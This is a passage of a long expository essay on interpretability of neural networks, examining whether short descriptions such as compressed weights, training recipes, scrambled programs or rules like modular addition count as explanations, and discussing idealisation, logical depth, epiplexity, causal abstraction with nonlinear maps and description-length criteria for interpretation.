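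Rudin recommends using models that people can understand from the start. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, but a model with three rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, predicts arrests equally well. She had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a black box. This is a good reason to try a simple model first, especially for tables of meaningful data. But nobody can write a chatbot as a few simple rules, so people who want to understand language models will need explanations that leave things out.

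### False simplifications in science

Scientists often explain things with models that they know to be false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they did not attract one another. For one mole of gas, it relates pressure p, volume V and temperature T by pV = RT, where R is a constant. A more accurate equation is

pV/RT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …,

where B, C and so on represent the effects of forces between molecules. If the gas is thin, V is large and the extra terms are tiny. For nitrogen at room temperature and atmospheric pressure, leaving them out changes the pressure by about 0.02%. At high pressure the omission matters, and scientists use other equations.

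In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, the philosopher Elgin (2022) argues that scientists should leave out details that make no difference, because too much detail hides patterns. For example, different liquids have the same shape at the moment a drop breaks off. A model that ignores gravity and treats the liquid as a vertical line shows why. A complete calculation for each liquid would make the common pattern hard to see.

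Elgin also points out that calling a model approximately true can mean several things:

- It is slightly wrong in every case.
- It is right in nearly every case, with a few outliers.
- It is right in the cases that scientists care about, even if these are a minority. Snell's law of refraction, for instance, fails for most materials.
- It is right about a group but not about any individual, like a model of car buyers as perfectly rational.

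A single fidelity score doesn't show whether a model is right about individual cases or only about the group. A model that is right only about the group might help a regulator check a bank's average lending, but it can't explain why the bank refused a particular applicant a loan.

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) uses idealisation to answer objections like Rudin's. His main example is LIME, a method for explaining a single decision. It makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the network's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model works differently from the network and sometimes gives a different output. Fleisher replies that the ideal gas law has the same two faults and still helps people understand gases.

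LIME helped expose a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. LIME's linear model did not accurately describe the classifier's calculations, but it showed which part of the picture the classifier was using.

Fleisher thinks an omission is more likely to be a useful idealisation if it makes the model simpler, marks a factor as irrelevant or draws attention to a pattern of interest. He admits that these signs aren't conclusive, since anyone can invent a simple, false model, and that LIME and similar methods often disagree about which features matter. His argument therefore shows that an inaccurate explanation can give real understanding, but not that any particular explanation does. The ideal gas law has an advantage over these explanations because physicists know when it fails.

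### Evidence that an omission makes no difference

A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution shows how an omission can mislead. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres and that nitrogen from farms spread much further. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, reports that the model's developers later removed this assumption because it attributed too much of the pollution to farms. The assumption might have been harmless for estimating pollution beside a motorway, but people were using the model to compare the two sources.

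Before testing an omission, we therefore have to say which question the explanation should answer and what would count as a different answer. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) illustrates this with the inputs on which a circuit's output differs most from its model's. In one task, the model has to give a plausible end date, and one of the worst prompts for the circuit is "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16". The model and the circuit both rank 95 first but differ on which years come next, so the omission matters only if we want more of the ranking than the first choice. In another task, which is to name the next parameter in program documentation, the omission changes the first choice on one of the worst inputs from "node" to "file".

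Sullivan describes three rules for testing whether an explanation leaves out only what makes no difference:

- *Map*: the explanation and the network give the same output on every input.
- *Elimination*: removing any combination of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant leaves the network's decision unchanged.
- *Probability*: one of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold.

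The map rule is stricter than most questions require, yet an explanation can satisfy it while using the wrong features. The elimination rule tests the features themselves and can be applied to one decision at a time. VPD applies the same idea to a model's weights by requiring that any combination of unneeded subcomponents be removable. But the number of combinations grows quickly. If an explanation treats 20 features as irrelevant, there are more than a million combinations to try, and possibly only one that changes the decision. The probability rule is easier to satisfy and may be enough for finding bugs, but a person who was refused a loan wants the actual reason rather than the most probable one.

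Elimination suggests a direct test for the COMPAS dispute. Someone with access to the program could change a person's recorded race, keep everything else the same and see whether the score changes. If the score never changed, COMPAS would not be using race directly. The test would not settle whether the scores are fair, because age and criminal history could still affect racial groups differently.

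An explanation should also hold when the inputs are changed in ways that would expose a wrong mechanism. *Position* (2026) recommends changing the data to preserve the proposed mechanism but break any shortcuts that could produce the same outputs. For the classifier of wolves and huskies, this could mean photographing huskies in snow and wolves on grass. If the classifier still recognised the animals, an explanation that mentioned only snow would be wrong.

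Random tests can put an upper bound on how often an explanation fails, but only for the kind of inputs they sample. If an explanation matches a network on N random inputs, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 3/N of such inputs. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million tests with no failures. For the lock, checking all 1,048,576 codes would take less work and would find the exception.

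The acceptable failure rate depends on the cost of an error. If one mistake costs $10 million, a failure rate of one in a million means an expected cost of $10 each time somebody relies on the explanation. That may be acceptable for a decision worth thousands of dollars, but not for one worth a few cents.

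## Short descriptions that explain nothing

A description can be short, match a network on every input, and still leave a reader with no idea how the network works. Four such descriptions count against the claim that compressing something is enough to understand it. Most people who discuss them still think compression and understanding are somehow linked, but add a further requirement.

### A ZIP file of the weights

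A ZIP file of a network's weights doesn't explain how the network works, even though ZIP loses nothing and probably shortens the weights more than any interpretability method does. VPD's full list of subcomponents, for example, is about as long as the matrices it came from. Jake Mendel, one of the researchers behind the parameter decomposition method APD, asked why the ZIP file should not count as understanding the network. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel takes up this question in a forum post, *You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes*.

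The saving comes from redundancy in how the weights are stored. Many language models store their weights in BFloat16, a 16-bit format that represents each number as ±m × 2ᴱ, with m between 1 and 2. For example, 0.0390625 is 1.25 × 2⁻⁵. One bit records the sign, eight record the exponent E and seven record m. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) measures how much information each part carries in recent language models. The sign and m hardly compress, but only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occur, and some are much more common than others. An ideal code therefore needs about 2.6 bits for the exponent instead of 8, which reduces the total from 16 bits to about 10.6.

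One commenter on the forum post guesses that ZIP saves space for "kinda boring reasons", namely that weights roughly follow a bell curve and that standard number formats store such numbers inefficiently. The commenter suggests zipping random numbers for comparison. *LCT* (2026) gives the amount of information in the exponents of random numbers from a bell curve, along with measurements of trained weights. *ZipServ* (2026) and *NeuralZip* (2026) report similar measurements.

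| Numbers to compress | Information in the exponent (bits) | Size after ideal compression |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers from a bell curve | 2.55 | 66% |
| Weights in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* | about 2.6 | 66% |
| Weights in *ZipServ* | 2.57 to 2.74 | 66 to 67% |
| Weights in *LCT* | 2.58 to 2.70 | 66 to 67% |
| Weights in *NeuralZip* | 2.69 to 3.35 | 67 to 71% |

The random numbers compress slightly better than the trained weights. Training may still produce the weights' distribution. *To Compress or Not?* (2025) attributes this distribution to noise that accumulates over many training steps, and *NeuralZip* suggests that the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, is responsible. But the saving hardly depends on what the network has learned to do. If we shuffled all the weights in a network, it would stop working, but each exponent would occur as often as before, so a code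 based on those frequencies would save exactly as much. Codes that also use patterns among neighbouring weights save only a little more. In *NeuralZip*, encoding exponents in groups of four saved another 0.016 to 0.429 bits per exponent.

A code that takes account of what the weights do can find regularities that ZIP misses. Another reply in the thread gives the example of a 2 × 2 matrix with the rows (0.587785, −0.809017) and (0.809017, 0.587785), which rotates points in a plane by 54 degrees. (The thread gives the angle as 36 degrees, but the entries are the cosine and sine of 54 degrees.) The angle can replace all four numbers, and it also describes what the matrix does. Specifying a whole number of degrees takes only log₂ 360, or about 8.5 bits.

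One answer to Mendel is therefore that ZIP compresses the wrong thing, a list of numbers instead of the functions they implement. That seems right, but it isn't enough to defend the general claim, because other short descriptions capture the function and still explain little.

### The recipe for training

A network's training code, data and random seed (a number that fixes all the random choices) are enough to reproduce its weights exactly. This recipe is long for a language model, since the training text usually takes up more space than the weights. AlphaZero learned without any human games, so its recipe is tiny, yet its weights hold megabytes of information about chess, according to *From Entropy to Epiplexity*.

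Someone who has the training recipe and wants to know why AlphaZero gave up a bishop has to repeat thousands of hours of computation. This only produces the weights, which everyone else trying to explain the move already had. A reply in the forum thread compares this with a differential equation, which may fit on one line even though calculating where the system goes can take a great deal of work.

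The recipe explains how the weights came about. It resembles Kitcher's pattern for explaining the size of a tower or a star by its origin and later changes. But a short explanation of where the weights came from can be almost no help in understanding how the network chooses a move.

### The shortest program, scrambled

The shortest program that computes a network's learned function would probably be very hard to read, because comments, descriptive names and repeated patterns add length that the program doesn't need. Charles Bennett points out in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) that a shortest program is incompressible, give or take a fixed number of bits. If it weren't, there would be an even shorter one.

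Even if the program were readable, we could scramble it. A reply in the forum thread describes rearranging the bits of a maximally compressed code. The result contains the same information, but nobody can read it until they reverse the rearrangement. This works as a counterexample only if the rearrangement has a short description. An arbitrary reordering of 1,000 bits takes about 8,500 bits to specify, far more than the program. But "write it backwards" takes very few, and so does a rule that generates a complicated reordering from a short key. A readable program and an unreadable one can therefore have almost the same length.

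Bennett mentions an extreme case, Chaitin's number omega, which is the probability that a randomly chosen program eventually stops. The first 50 binary digits of omega contain enough information to work out whether each program of up to 50 bits ever stops. A table with an entry for every string of up to 50 bits would have more than two quadrillion entries. Omega compresses that table into 50 digits, but working out the answers from them would take far too long to do in practice.

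### A rule that matches every output

The last counterexample is short, fast and readable. Suppose a network takes two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and always returns their sum modulo 113. A table of its outputs has 12,769 entries of about 6.8 bits each, or roughly 87,000 bits. The Python expression `(a+b)%113` is ten characters including the newline, or 80 bits, and is right every time.

Yip and colleagues found that their network for addition modulo 59 places numbers on circles and uses 512 ReLU units to approximate an integral. The expression `(a+b)%59` would describe the network's outputs equally well, but it contains nothing about how the network adds.

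Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between three kinds of account of a system. A *computational* account gives the goal of the system's calculation, an *algorithmic* account gives the steps and the representations they work on, and an *implementation* account describes the machinery that carries them out. "It adds modulo 113" is a good computational account, and it is enough for someone who only wants to predict the outputs. But it can't settle a dispute about which algorithm the network uses. *Evaluating Explanations* cites two research teams that agreed on the task a network performed but proposed incompatible mechanisms for it.

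### Answering a question from a small part

Several additional requirements could separate explanations from other short descriptions. None of them excludes all four counterexamples.

| Requirement | Compressed weights | Training recipe | Scrambled program | "It adds modulo 113" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local decodability | Excludes ordinary ZIP files only | Excludes it | Doesn't exclude it | Excludes it only if questions cover activations |
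| Compositionality | Excludes them | Excludes it | Excludes it if scrambled as a whole | Doesn't exclude it |
| A limit on computing time | Doesn't exclude them | Excludes it if the limit is below the training time | Excludes it only if unscrambling is slow | Doesn't exclude it |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | Doesn't exclude them | Doesn't exclude it | Doesn't exclude it | Excludes it |

Gietelink Oldenziel suggests *local decodability*, which means that we can answer a question about one part of the network by reading only a small part of the description. Similarly, people who understand a subject can usually answer a specific question without going over everything they know. An ordinary ZIP file isn't locally decodable because it replaces repeated data with references to earlier data, so to read something near the end we may have to unpack much of what comes before.

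However, this is specific to ZIP. We could divide a million weights into 1,000 blocks, compress each separately and add a list of where the blocks start. The list would take about 24,000 bits, compared with 10.6 million for the weights, and we could read any weight by unpacking a single block. *ZipServ* uses a fixed-length code for the exponents, which also makes individual weights easy to find. Files like these are short and locally decodable, but they explain no more than a ZIP file does.

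The forum post also suggests that a description may have to be much longer to be accessible. It cites a theorem about *locally decodable codes*, which let a reader recover any bit of a message from a few positions in the encoded version. If the reader may look at only two positions, the encoded version must grow exponentially with the length of the message.

That theorem applies to codes that still work when some of the encoded bits are wrong. The Hadamard code shows why such codes take so much space. For every subset of the message's bits, it records whether the number of 1s is odd or even. To recover one bit of the message, we choose a subset at random and compare its entry with the entry for the same subset with that bit added or removed. If the entries differ, the bit is 1. There are so many pairs that a few wrong entries rarely matter, but a 10-bit message becomes 1,024 bits long, and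 a 1,000-bit message would become 2¹⁰⁰⁰ bits.

An explanation stored on a reliable disk doesn't need this protection. If we write down a 1,000-bit message as it is, it stays 1,000 bits long and we can read any bit by looking at one position. Compressing data in small blocks does make the result somewhat longer, because the code can't use patterns that span several blocks. But the theorem gives no reason to expect an exponential trade-off between keeping a description short and making it accessible. *Evaluating Explanations*, which lists local decodability as a possible virtue of explanations, also takes this trade-off from error-correcting codes, so the same caution applies there.

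Requiring local decodability excludes the training recipe, since every weight depends on all the data and every training step. It doesn't exclude the scrambled program, because rearranging bits changes which bits we have to read but not how many. The expression for modular addition meets the requirement if we ask only about the network's outputs, but not if we may also ask about its activations, which the expression doesn't describe.

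### Parts that make sense by themselves

Another reply in the thread objects to the assumption that the parts of an explanation must be parts of the original file. "Weight number 5,000" is part of the file, but hardly anyone wants to know about it. The parts of a good explanation may be more abstract. A further suggestion is that understanding needs *compositional* compression, in which clear connections between the parts let us reason about one part without unpacking the whole.

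This requirement excludes compressed weights even when we can look up each weight separately, because the effect of one weight usually depends on thousands of others. It also excludes the training recipe. We can merge two sets of training data with a line of code, but the resulting network is not simply the two separate networks side by side. The thread makes a similar point about differential equations. We can easily link two equations by adding a term, but we then have to work out the combined system's behaviour from scratch.

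A program scrambled as a whole isn't compositional either, since no part makes sense until we unscramble everything. But we could scramble each part separately and leave the connections alone, so a compositional program can still have unreadable parts.

The modular addition expression passes because its two parts, a sum and a remainder, each make sense without the other. But they may not be the network's parts, because a network that works with points on circles doesn't need to compute the ordinary sum.

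Nobody in the thread offers a way to measure compositionality. Independent additivity, the condition that Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey placed on the entries of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, comes closest to a concrete version. That condition applies to activations, and nobody has an equally clear one for a whole computation.

### Limits on computing time

The training recipe and omega are both short descriptions that take a very long time to use. Bennett's *logical depth* measures complexity by this kind of computing time. An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps could be made at least s bits shorter. Bennett treats an object's shortest program as the most plausible account of its origin, and the removable bits in a longer program as ad hoc assumptions. Any program that produces a deep object quickly contains many such assumptions,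 so it is an implausible account of the object's origin.

A random string is shallow because its shortest program just contains the string and prints it. A string of a million zeros is also shallow. AlphaZero's weights are probably deep. Suppose they take 10 million bits and the training recipe takes 100,000. A program that stores the weights and prints them is fast, but the recipe is 9.9 million bits shorter. If no program is both much faster than the recipe and nearly as short, the weights are about as deep as the training run is long.

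Bennett's main result, the *slow growth law*, is that a fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. He gives the example of a flask of sterile nutrient, which won't quickly turn into a culture of bacteria unless somebody adds a bacterium. If a network's weights are deep, a short description of them takes a long time to unpack, and one that unpacks quickly is longer than necessary.

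Logical depth explains what is wrong with the recipe, but it doesn't determine which description to prefer, because Bennett deliberately doesn't specify how many extra computing steps are acceptable to save a bit. Depth is also hard to apply, since proving that an object is deep takes exponential effort, and no general method can prove that an object is shallow. Bennett also defines *cryptic* objects, whose near-shortest programs are computationally hard to find from the object itself. If a network's weights are cryptic, they may have a short description that no interpretability method could find in a reasonable time.

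*Epiplexity*, the measure that *From Entropy to Epiplexity* introduces, adds a time limit to the two-part code. For data X and a time limit T, we consider every program P that can generate samples, and calculate the probability of any possible data, within T steps. We then choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity of the data, which is the structure that somebody with that much computing time can extract. The second term is the *time-bounded entropy*, which is whatever still looks random to them.

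The paper's main results show how much the time limit matters:

- **Pseudorandom numbers.** The output of a good generator has a short program, but to anyone with a realistic time limit it has almost maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity.
- **The order of description.** Without a time limit, describing X and then Y takes about as many bits as describing Y and then X. With one, the order can matter, for example if Y is easy to calculate from X but X is hard to recover from Y.
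- **Growing structure.** If functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse exist, there are data whose epiplexity grows without limit as the data get longer. The proof guarantees only very slow growth, in proportion to the logarithm of the length.

In an experiment in the same paper, a shorter description replaced a more informative one. The experiment used a *cellular automaton*, a row of black and white cells that all change at each step according to a fixed rule. Under the rule used, patterns form, travel along the row and collide. The researchers trained networks to predict the row many steps ahead. With limited computing power, the best networks apparently learned about these patterns and their collisions, and the measured epiplexity rose as computing power increased. Past a certain point, a network that worked out every intermediate step did better, and the epiplexity suddenly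 fell. This network had probably learned to apply the rule repeatedly, which takes a shorter program. But someone may learn more about what the automaton does from the longer description, which includes the patterns and collisions.

A natural limit on an explanation of a network is that it should produce outputs about as quickly as the network does. Training a language model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, while running it on one token takes about 2N. Getting a first prediction from the training recipe therefore takes about 3D times as much computation as getting it from the trained network, or six billion times as much for a model trained on two billion tokens.

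A time limit excludes the training recipe only if it is shorter than the training time. If it is longer, the recipe is acceptable, and the paper's own estimates of epiplexity describe networks by encoding their training runs. A time limit also doesn't exclude compressed weights, which unpack quickly, or the modular addition expression, which runs faster than the network. It excludes a scrambled program only if unscrambling takes a long time.

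### Faithfulness and other virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that good explanations compress, but write that explanations "are not *merely* compressions". They also use the example of a zip file. On their view, an explanation in mechanistic interpretability is *valid* only if it meets four conditions:

- It is about the network itself, not the software around it.
- It refers to things that really exist in the network.
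- It leads step by step from cause to effect, without gaps.
- It makes predictions that a test could prove wrong.

The explanation should also be mechanistically faithful. This excludes "It adds modulo 113", which gives the result without the network's steps.

Faithfulness does not exclude the other three counterexamples. Unzipping the weights or retraining the network from the recipe can reproduce every activation exactly, and a scrambled program can still follow the network's own steps. *Evaluating Explanations* describes a version of this problem with the *straightforward explanation*, a complete record of the network's calculations on an input. The record is valid and perfectly accurate, but it isn't a good explanation because it is extremely long and treats every input separately.

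The paper ranks valid explanations by their *explanatory virtues*, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. These include accuracy, consistency, the use of general laws and *unification*, which means connecting observations that seemed unrelated. The paper considers simplicity, success on new data and being *hard to vary* especially important. Compression is relevant mainly to simplicity. Having one virtue isn't enough. Conspiracy theories, for example, often unify many puzzling facts, but they need many ad hoc assumptions to do it.

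Being hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch, means that we can't easily change the details of an explanation and keep its predictions. For example, a Greek myth explains winter by the sadness of the goddess Demeter while her daughter is in the underworld. We could replace any of the characters and still predict one winter a year. We can't do that with the tilt of the Earth's axis, which also explains why the seasons are reversed in Australia. The paper makes this precise by calling an explanation E hard to vary if no small edit increases

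log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the observed data and k(E) is the complexity of E.

If we measure k(E) in bits and reverse the sign, this is the total length of a two-part code, so an explanation is hard to vary if no small edit shortens that total. A shortest program passes this test, scrambled or not, because no edit can save more than a few bits and almost any edit would ruin the output. It also predicts new data perfectly if it computes the network's whole learned function. So two of the three most important virtues don't rule out the scrambled program, and simplicity, measured in bits, favours it.

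The paper's definition of simplicity can penalize a scrambled program, because it measures an explanation's length relative to a *background theory*, which is what we already accept. If the background theory doesn't contain the rule for unscrambling the program, we have to add that rule to the explanation. But the rule may take only a few dozen bits, which is a very small penalty for a program that nobody can read.

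## Short in which language, and for which reader

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Under the invariance theorem, the lengths in two languages can differ by up to about the length of a simulator, a program that runs one language in the other. Even a one-kilobyte simulator is 8,000 bits long, about 80 times the length of the complete description of the network with 256 inputs. Two languages could therefore rank explanations of that network in opposite orders without violating the theorem.

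### Two languages, two rankings

Take the majority rule again, without its three exceptions. One program counts the 1s and checks whether there are more than four. Another sorts the eight bits and reads off the fourth from the bottom. We can write both programs in two toy languages that share 15 symbols:

- The digits 1 to 8.
- Two square brackets, which repeat whatever is between them as often as the digit in front of them indicates.
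- `→`, which moves a pointer to the next bit, and from the last bit back to the first.
- `O`, which puts the bit at the pointer and the bit after it in ascending order.
- `+`, which adds the bit at the pointer to a running total.
- `>`, which checks whether the total exceeds the digit that follows.
- `@`, which reads off the bit at the position that follows.

One language adds the symbol `Σ`, which counts the 1s, and the other adds `S`, which sorts the bits. Each language then has 16 symbols, so each symbol takes 4 bits.

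| Program | In the language with `Σ` | In the language with `S` |
|---|---|---|
| Count the 1s | `Σ>4` (12 bits) | `8[+→]>4` (28 bits) |
| Sort the bits | `7[7[O→]→]@4` (44 bits) | `S@4` (12 bits) |

Counting is 32 bits shorter than sorting in one language and 16 bits longer in the other. The two programs agree on all 256 inputs, so they need the same list of exceptions, which can't change the ranking. If the network counts, somebody who uses the language with `S` will choose the wrong mechanism even if their arithmetic is correct. If both languages allowed definitions, either could define its missing symbol once for a few dozen bits and then reuse it. That would hardly affect a description of a million bits, but here the definition would be longer than a whole program.

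We could choose the language closest to the network's own operations. A single ReLU unit can count, so a code based on weighted sums and ReLUs would favour counting. That is a reasonable way to settle this case, but a network's raw weights are already in that language, and nobody can read them.

In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Michael Timothy Bennett (2024) makes the general point that simplicity is a property of a model's form, while success on new data is a property of its function, and the same function can have many forms. He accepts that simpler models tend to generalise better in practice, but argues that any such correlation depends on how one interprets the form. (He is not the Charles Bennett who defined logical depth.)

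### Complexity hidden in the translation

The length of a rule also leaves out whatever is needed to connect the rule to the network. Suppose someone claims that a network counts the 1s in its input. In one layer, the activations form a different pattern for each of the 256 inputs, in no recognisable order. A table can always produce the right count from that layer by assigning each pattern a number from 0 to 8. At log₂ 9 bits per entry, the table takes about 811 bits, while the counting program takes 12. Anyone who reports only the 12 bits has moved the complexity into the table, which does the counting.

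Researchers try to rule this out by intervening in the network. In *causal abstraction*, an algorithm describes a network if changing a step in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. The test works as follows:

1. Choose an *alignment map*, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations as a new set of variables.
2. Assign some of these variables to each step of the algorithm.
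3. Run the network on one input, but replace the variables for one step with the values they have on a second input.
4. Translate the result back into activations and let the network finish.
5. Make the same replacement in the algorithm and compare the two answers.

The share of replacements after which the answers agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. Most studies use only linear maps, such as rotations, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove what happens without that restriction. They make five assumptions:

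- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm that gives the same outputs as the network also matches it perfectly under interventions, provided that the replacement values are ones that actual inputs can produce. Outputs can't settle choices like the one between counting and sorting, and the theorem shows that interventions can't either if any map is allowed.

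The assumptions show how a map can do this. The activations still identify the input, so the map can look up what the algorithm would have computed at that step. After the replacement, the map can select activations that lead to the answer the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

A theorem about which maps exist doesn't show that researchers would find one, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some, using small neural networks as the nonlinear maps. In the first task, a network had to compare four groups of four numbers and report whether "the first two groups are equal" and "the last two groups are equal" have the same truth value. Where a trained network seemed to store these two comparisons depended on the kind of map. With linear maps, the comparisons showed up in the early layers but much less clearly in the third, while with nonlinear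 maps the match was nearly perfect in all three. With the most complex map, accuracy exceeded 80% even on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing.

The second task used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then says that Kristi gave something to somebody. The model should name Juana. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate step, which records whether the giver is the person the text named first or second.

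| Model | Does it learn the task? | Match with a nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|
| 160 and 410 million parameters, trained | Yes | Nearly perfect |
| 31 and 70 million parameters, trained | No | Possible, but less accurate |
| All sizes, with random weights | No | Perfect |

The model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect match from the start. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model had finished training. This suggests that linear maps reveal more about the model. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they can't justify it formally. However, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may have been doing part of the task.

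Some results were less damaging to causal abstraction. An algorithm that first copies one of the four groups scored only about 50% with every map, probably because the maps were too small. The nonlinear maps for the language models also did badly when people in the test texts had names that weren't in the training texts. Testing a map on sufficiently different inputs can therefore reveal that it has memorised its examples. An ordinary held-out test isn't enough, because the maps did generalise to new examples that used names from the training texts.

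Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers face a dilemma. If they allow only linear maps, they may miss information that a network stores nonlinearly, and there is growing evidence that networks sometimes store information this way. If they allow any map, every match succeeds. Between these extremes, there is no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. The same problem arose earlier for *probes*, small models trained to read information from activations. In 2020, Voita and Titov proposed judging probes by description length.

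### Charging for the map

Philosophers encountered this problem in a more extreme form. *Computation in Context* (Curtis-Trudel, 2024) reconstructs an argument by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that every physical system runs every program. A rock in the sun passes through many microscopic states, and we can group them so that each group stands for one state of a program and the rock's changes match the program's steps. Computational explanations would then be empty. We couldn't explain why a laptop sorts a list slowly by saying that it runs selection sort instead of the faster mergesort, because it would be running both.

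Philosophers have proposed many restrictions to block the argument, and Curtis-Trudel finds no clear winner among them. He suggests that a computational description is always relative to a way of labelling the system's states. Similarly, a pile of cards contains 52 things if we count cards and one if we count packs. Once the context fixes what to count, there is a right answer. Restricting alignment maps to linear ones fixes a labelling in this sense, but researchers still need a reason to choose that labelling.

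Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, ranks rival interpretations of a physical system by their Kolmogorov complexity, with lower being better. He treats an interpretation as a pair of functions, one from states of the system to states of an abstract machine, and the other from inputs of the machine to interventions in the system. What the machine would do under other conditions must also correspond to what the system would do. Interpreting a rock as a sorting program would require a gigantic table, so that interpretation would rank far below the ordinary interpretation of a laptop.

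The Santa Fe Institute describes a later paper in which Millhouse proposes a criterion for how real a pattern is. As an example of a spurious pattern, he uses researchers who scanned a dead salmon's brain and found a signal that correlated with thinking about other people's perspectives. The networks with random weights provide a similar check on causal abstraction. If a method finds the algorithm in them too, finding it in a trained network is weak evidence.

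Including the map's length in the total excludes the 811-bit table, but it doesn't settle the choice between explanations that are closer in length. Suppose a network sorts its bits, and one layer contains the sorted list. Adding up the sorted bits gives the count, so in the language with `Σ` a map from this layer to the counting program's total takes one symbol, or 4 bits. The counting program and its map together take 16 bits, which is still shorter than the sorting program, which needs no map but takes 44 bits. The counting program does match the network, since replacing the sorted list would change the output just as replacing the count does, but it leaves out every step by which the network put the bits in order.

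Finding a short map proves that an interpretation has low Kolmogorov complexity, but failing to find one for a rival interpretation doesn't prove that the rival's complexity is high, because Kolmogorov complexity isn't computable.

Complicated machines also need longer maps than simple ones, even when the interpretation is correct. The criterion in *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* (Millhouse, 2018) allows for this by discounting an interpretation's complexity by the complexity of the machine, though Millhouse admits that he had been "somewhat vague" about what exactly the machine's complexity is. He also considers an objection about computers that imitate other computers by running a program. Such computers may use virtual memory, which moves data around while a program runs, so the map from the hardware to the imitated machine could be complex even though the imitation is genuine.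 Millhouse replies that the objection overstates this complexity. His criterion was also meant to give degrees, so a somewhat longer map makes an interpretation worse without ruling it out.

### Representation cost and interpretation cost

Millhouse's map leads from a physical system to an abstract machine. An explanation also has to relate the machine to ideas a person has. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, try to include this step in the description length.

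One approach represents a network as a diagram of boxes and wires, and specifies the function each box computes. An interpretation then describes each part in human terms. One can get this description from the part's place in the diagram or from the function it computes, and the two descriptions must agree. The description must also be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct each box's function to within a stated error, so calling every box "a mathematical function" would be true but insufficient.

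The total length has two terms:

L(M, I) = L_rep(M) + L_int(M, I).

The *representation cost*, L_rep, is the number of bits needed to describe the wiring plus the number needed to describe each box's function. The *interpretation cost*, L_int, is the number of bits needed to describe how to turn those functions into human terms. L_int depends on the reader because it grows with the gap between the functions and the concepts the reader already has.

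Gauderis and colleagues prove that this total is an upper bound on the length of the shortest description of the explanation itself. The proof has two steps. Somebody who knows the network's function and the method of interpretation can produce the explanation, so it needs no more bits than those two together. And somebody who knows the boxes and the wiring can reconstruct the network's function. (In a fixed programming language, each step also adds a small constant.)

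A *refinement* rewrites the diagram without changing what the network computes. It is *compressive* if it doesn't increase the representation cost. The *parsimony criterion* states when a compressive refinement is worthwhile:

decrease in representation cost ≥ increase in interpretation cost.

If a new diagram saves 80 bits, for example, it may be up to 80 bits harder to put into human terms.

Gauderis and colleagues calculate how many bits it takes to represent a small classifier that takes 64 numbers as input and recognises two animals and two colours. They allow 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire. The last column of the table shows the result if each box or wire took 100 bits instead.

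| Diagram | Boxes and wires | Weights | Bits at 16 each | Bits at 100 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box for everything | 3 | 256 | 2,096 | 2,348 |
| Separate outputs, but colour also uses the animal pathway | 10 | 208 | 1,824 | 2,664 |
| Separate pathways for animal and colour | 9 | 200 | 1,744 | 2,500 |

They comment that the specific constants matter less than which diagram is shorter, but which one is shorter also depends on the constants. Separate pathways always have a shorter description than entangled ones here, because they need fewer weights, boxes and wires. But if each box or wire takes more than about 75 bits to describe, the single box has the shortest description, even though it explains the least.

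The criterion is a rearrangement of the definition, so it is useful only to the extent that we can measure both sides. Representation cost is easy to calculate once we have chosen a code. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate interpretation cost, and for the classifier Gauderis and colleagues judge, without measuring, that separating the pathways doesn't raise it. Also, an exact refinement leaves the network's function unchanged, so if the method of interpretation stays the same, the explanation of the whole network does too. The refinement shortens the route to that explanation, which may help a reader, but it doesn't reduce the length of the explanation's shortest description.

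Refinements also differ in what they have to preserve. A transcoder has to match one component of the original network at a time, so it can't use a regularity that spans several components. Methods that have to match only the final output can find such regularities, but researchers may then be unable to trace parts of the new diagram back to parts of the original.

### Whether a human-friendly code is circular

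Gauderis and colleagues cite a conjecture by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the *weak principle of explanatory optimism*, as a reason to expect short representations to be easy to interpret. Roughly, the conjecture is that people can understand most of an intelligent system's important behaviour if the system has implicit explanatory knowledge that isn't too complex. The intuition is that a network that does a task well has to use the task's regularities, and people often have concepts for the same regularities.

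They then build this optimism into the code. Every code implies a probability distribution, so they choose a distribution that gives higher probability, and therefore shorter descriptions, to representations they expect people to understand, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. If representations with shorter descriptions are never harder to interpret, every compressive refinement satisfies the parsimony criterion, because there is no added difficulty of interpretation for the savings in length to offset.

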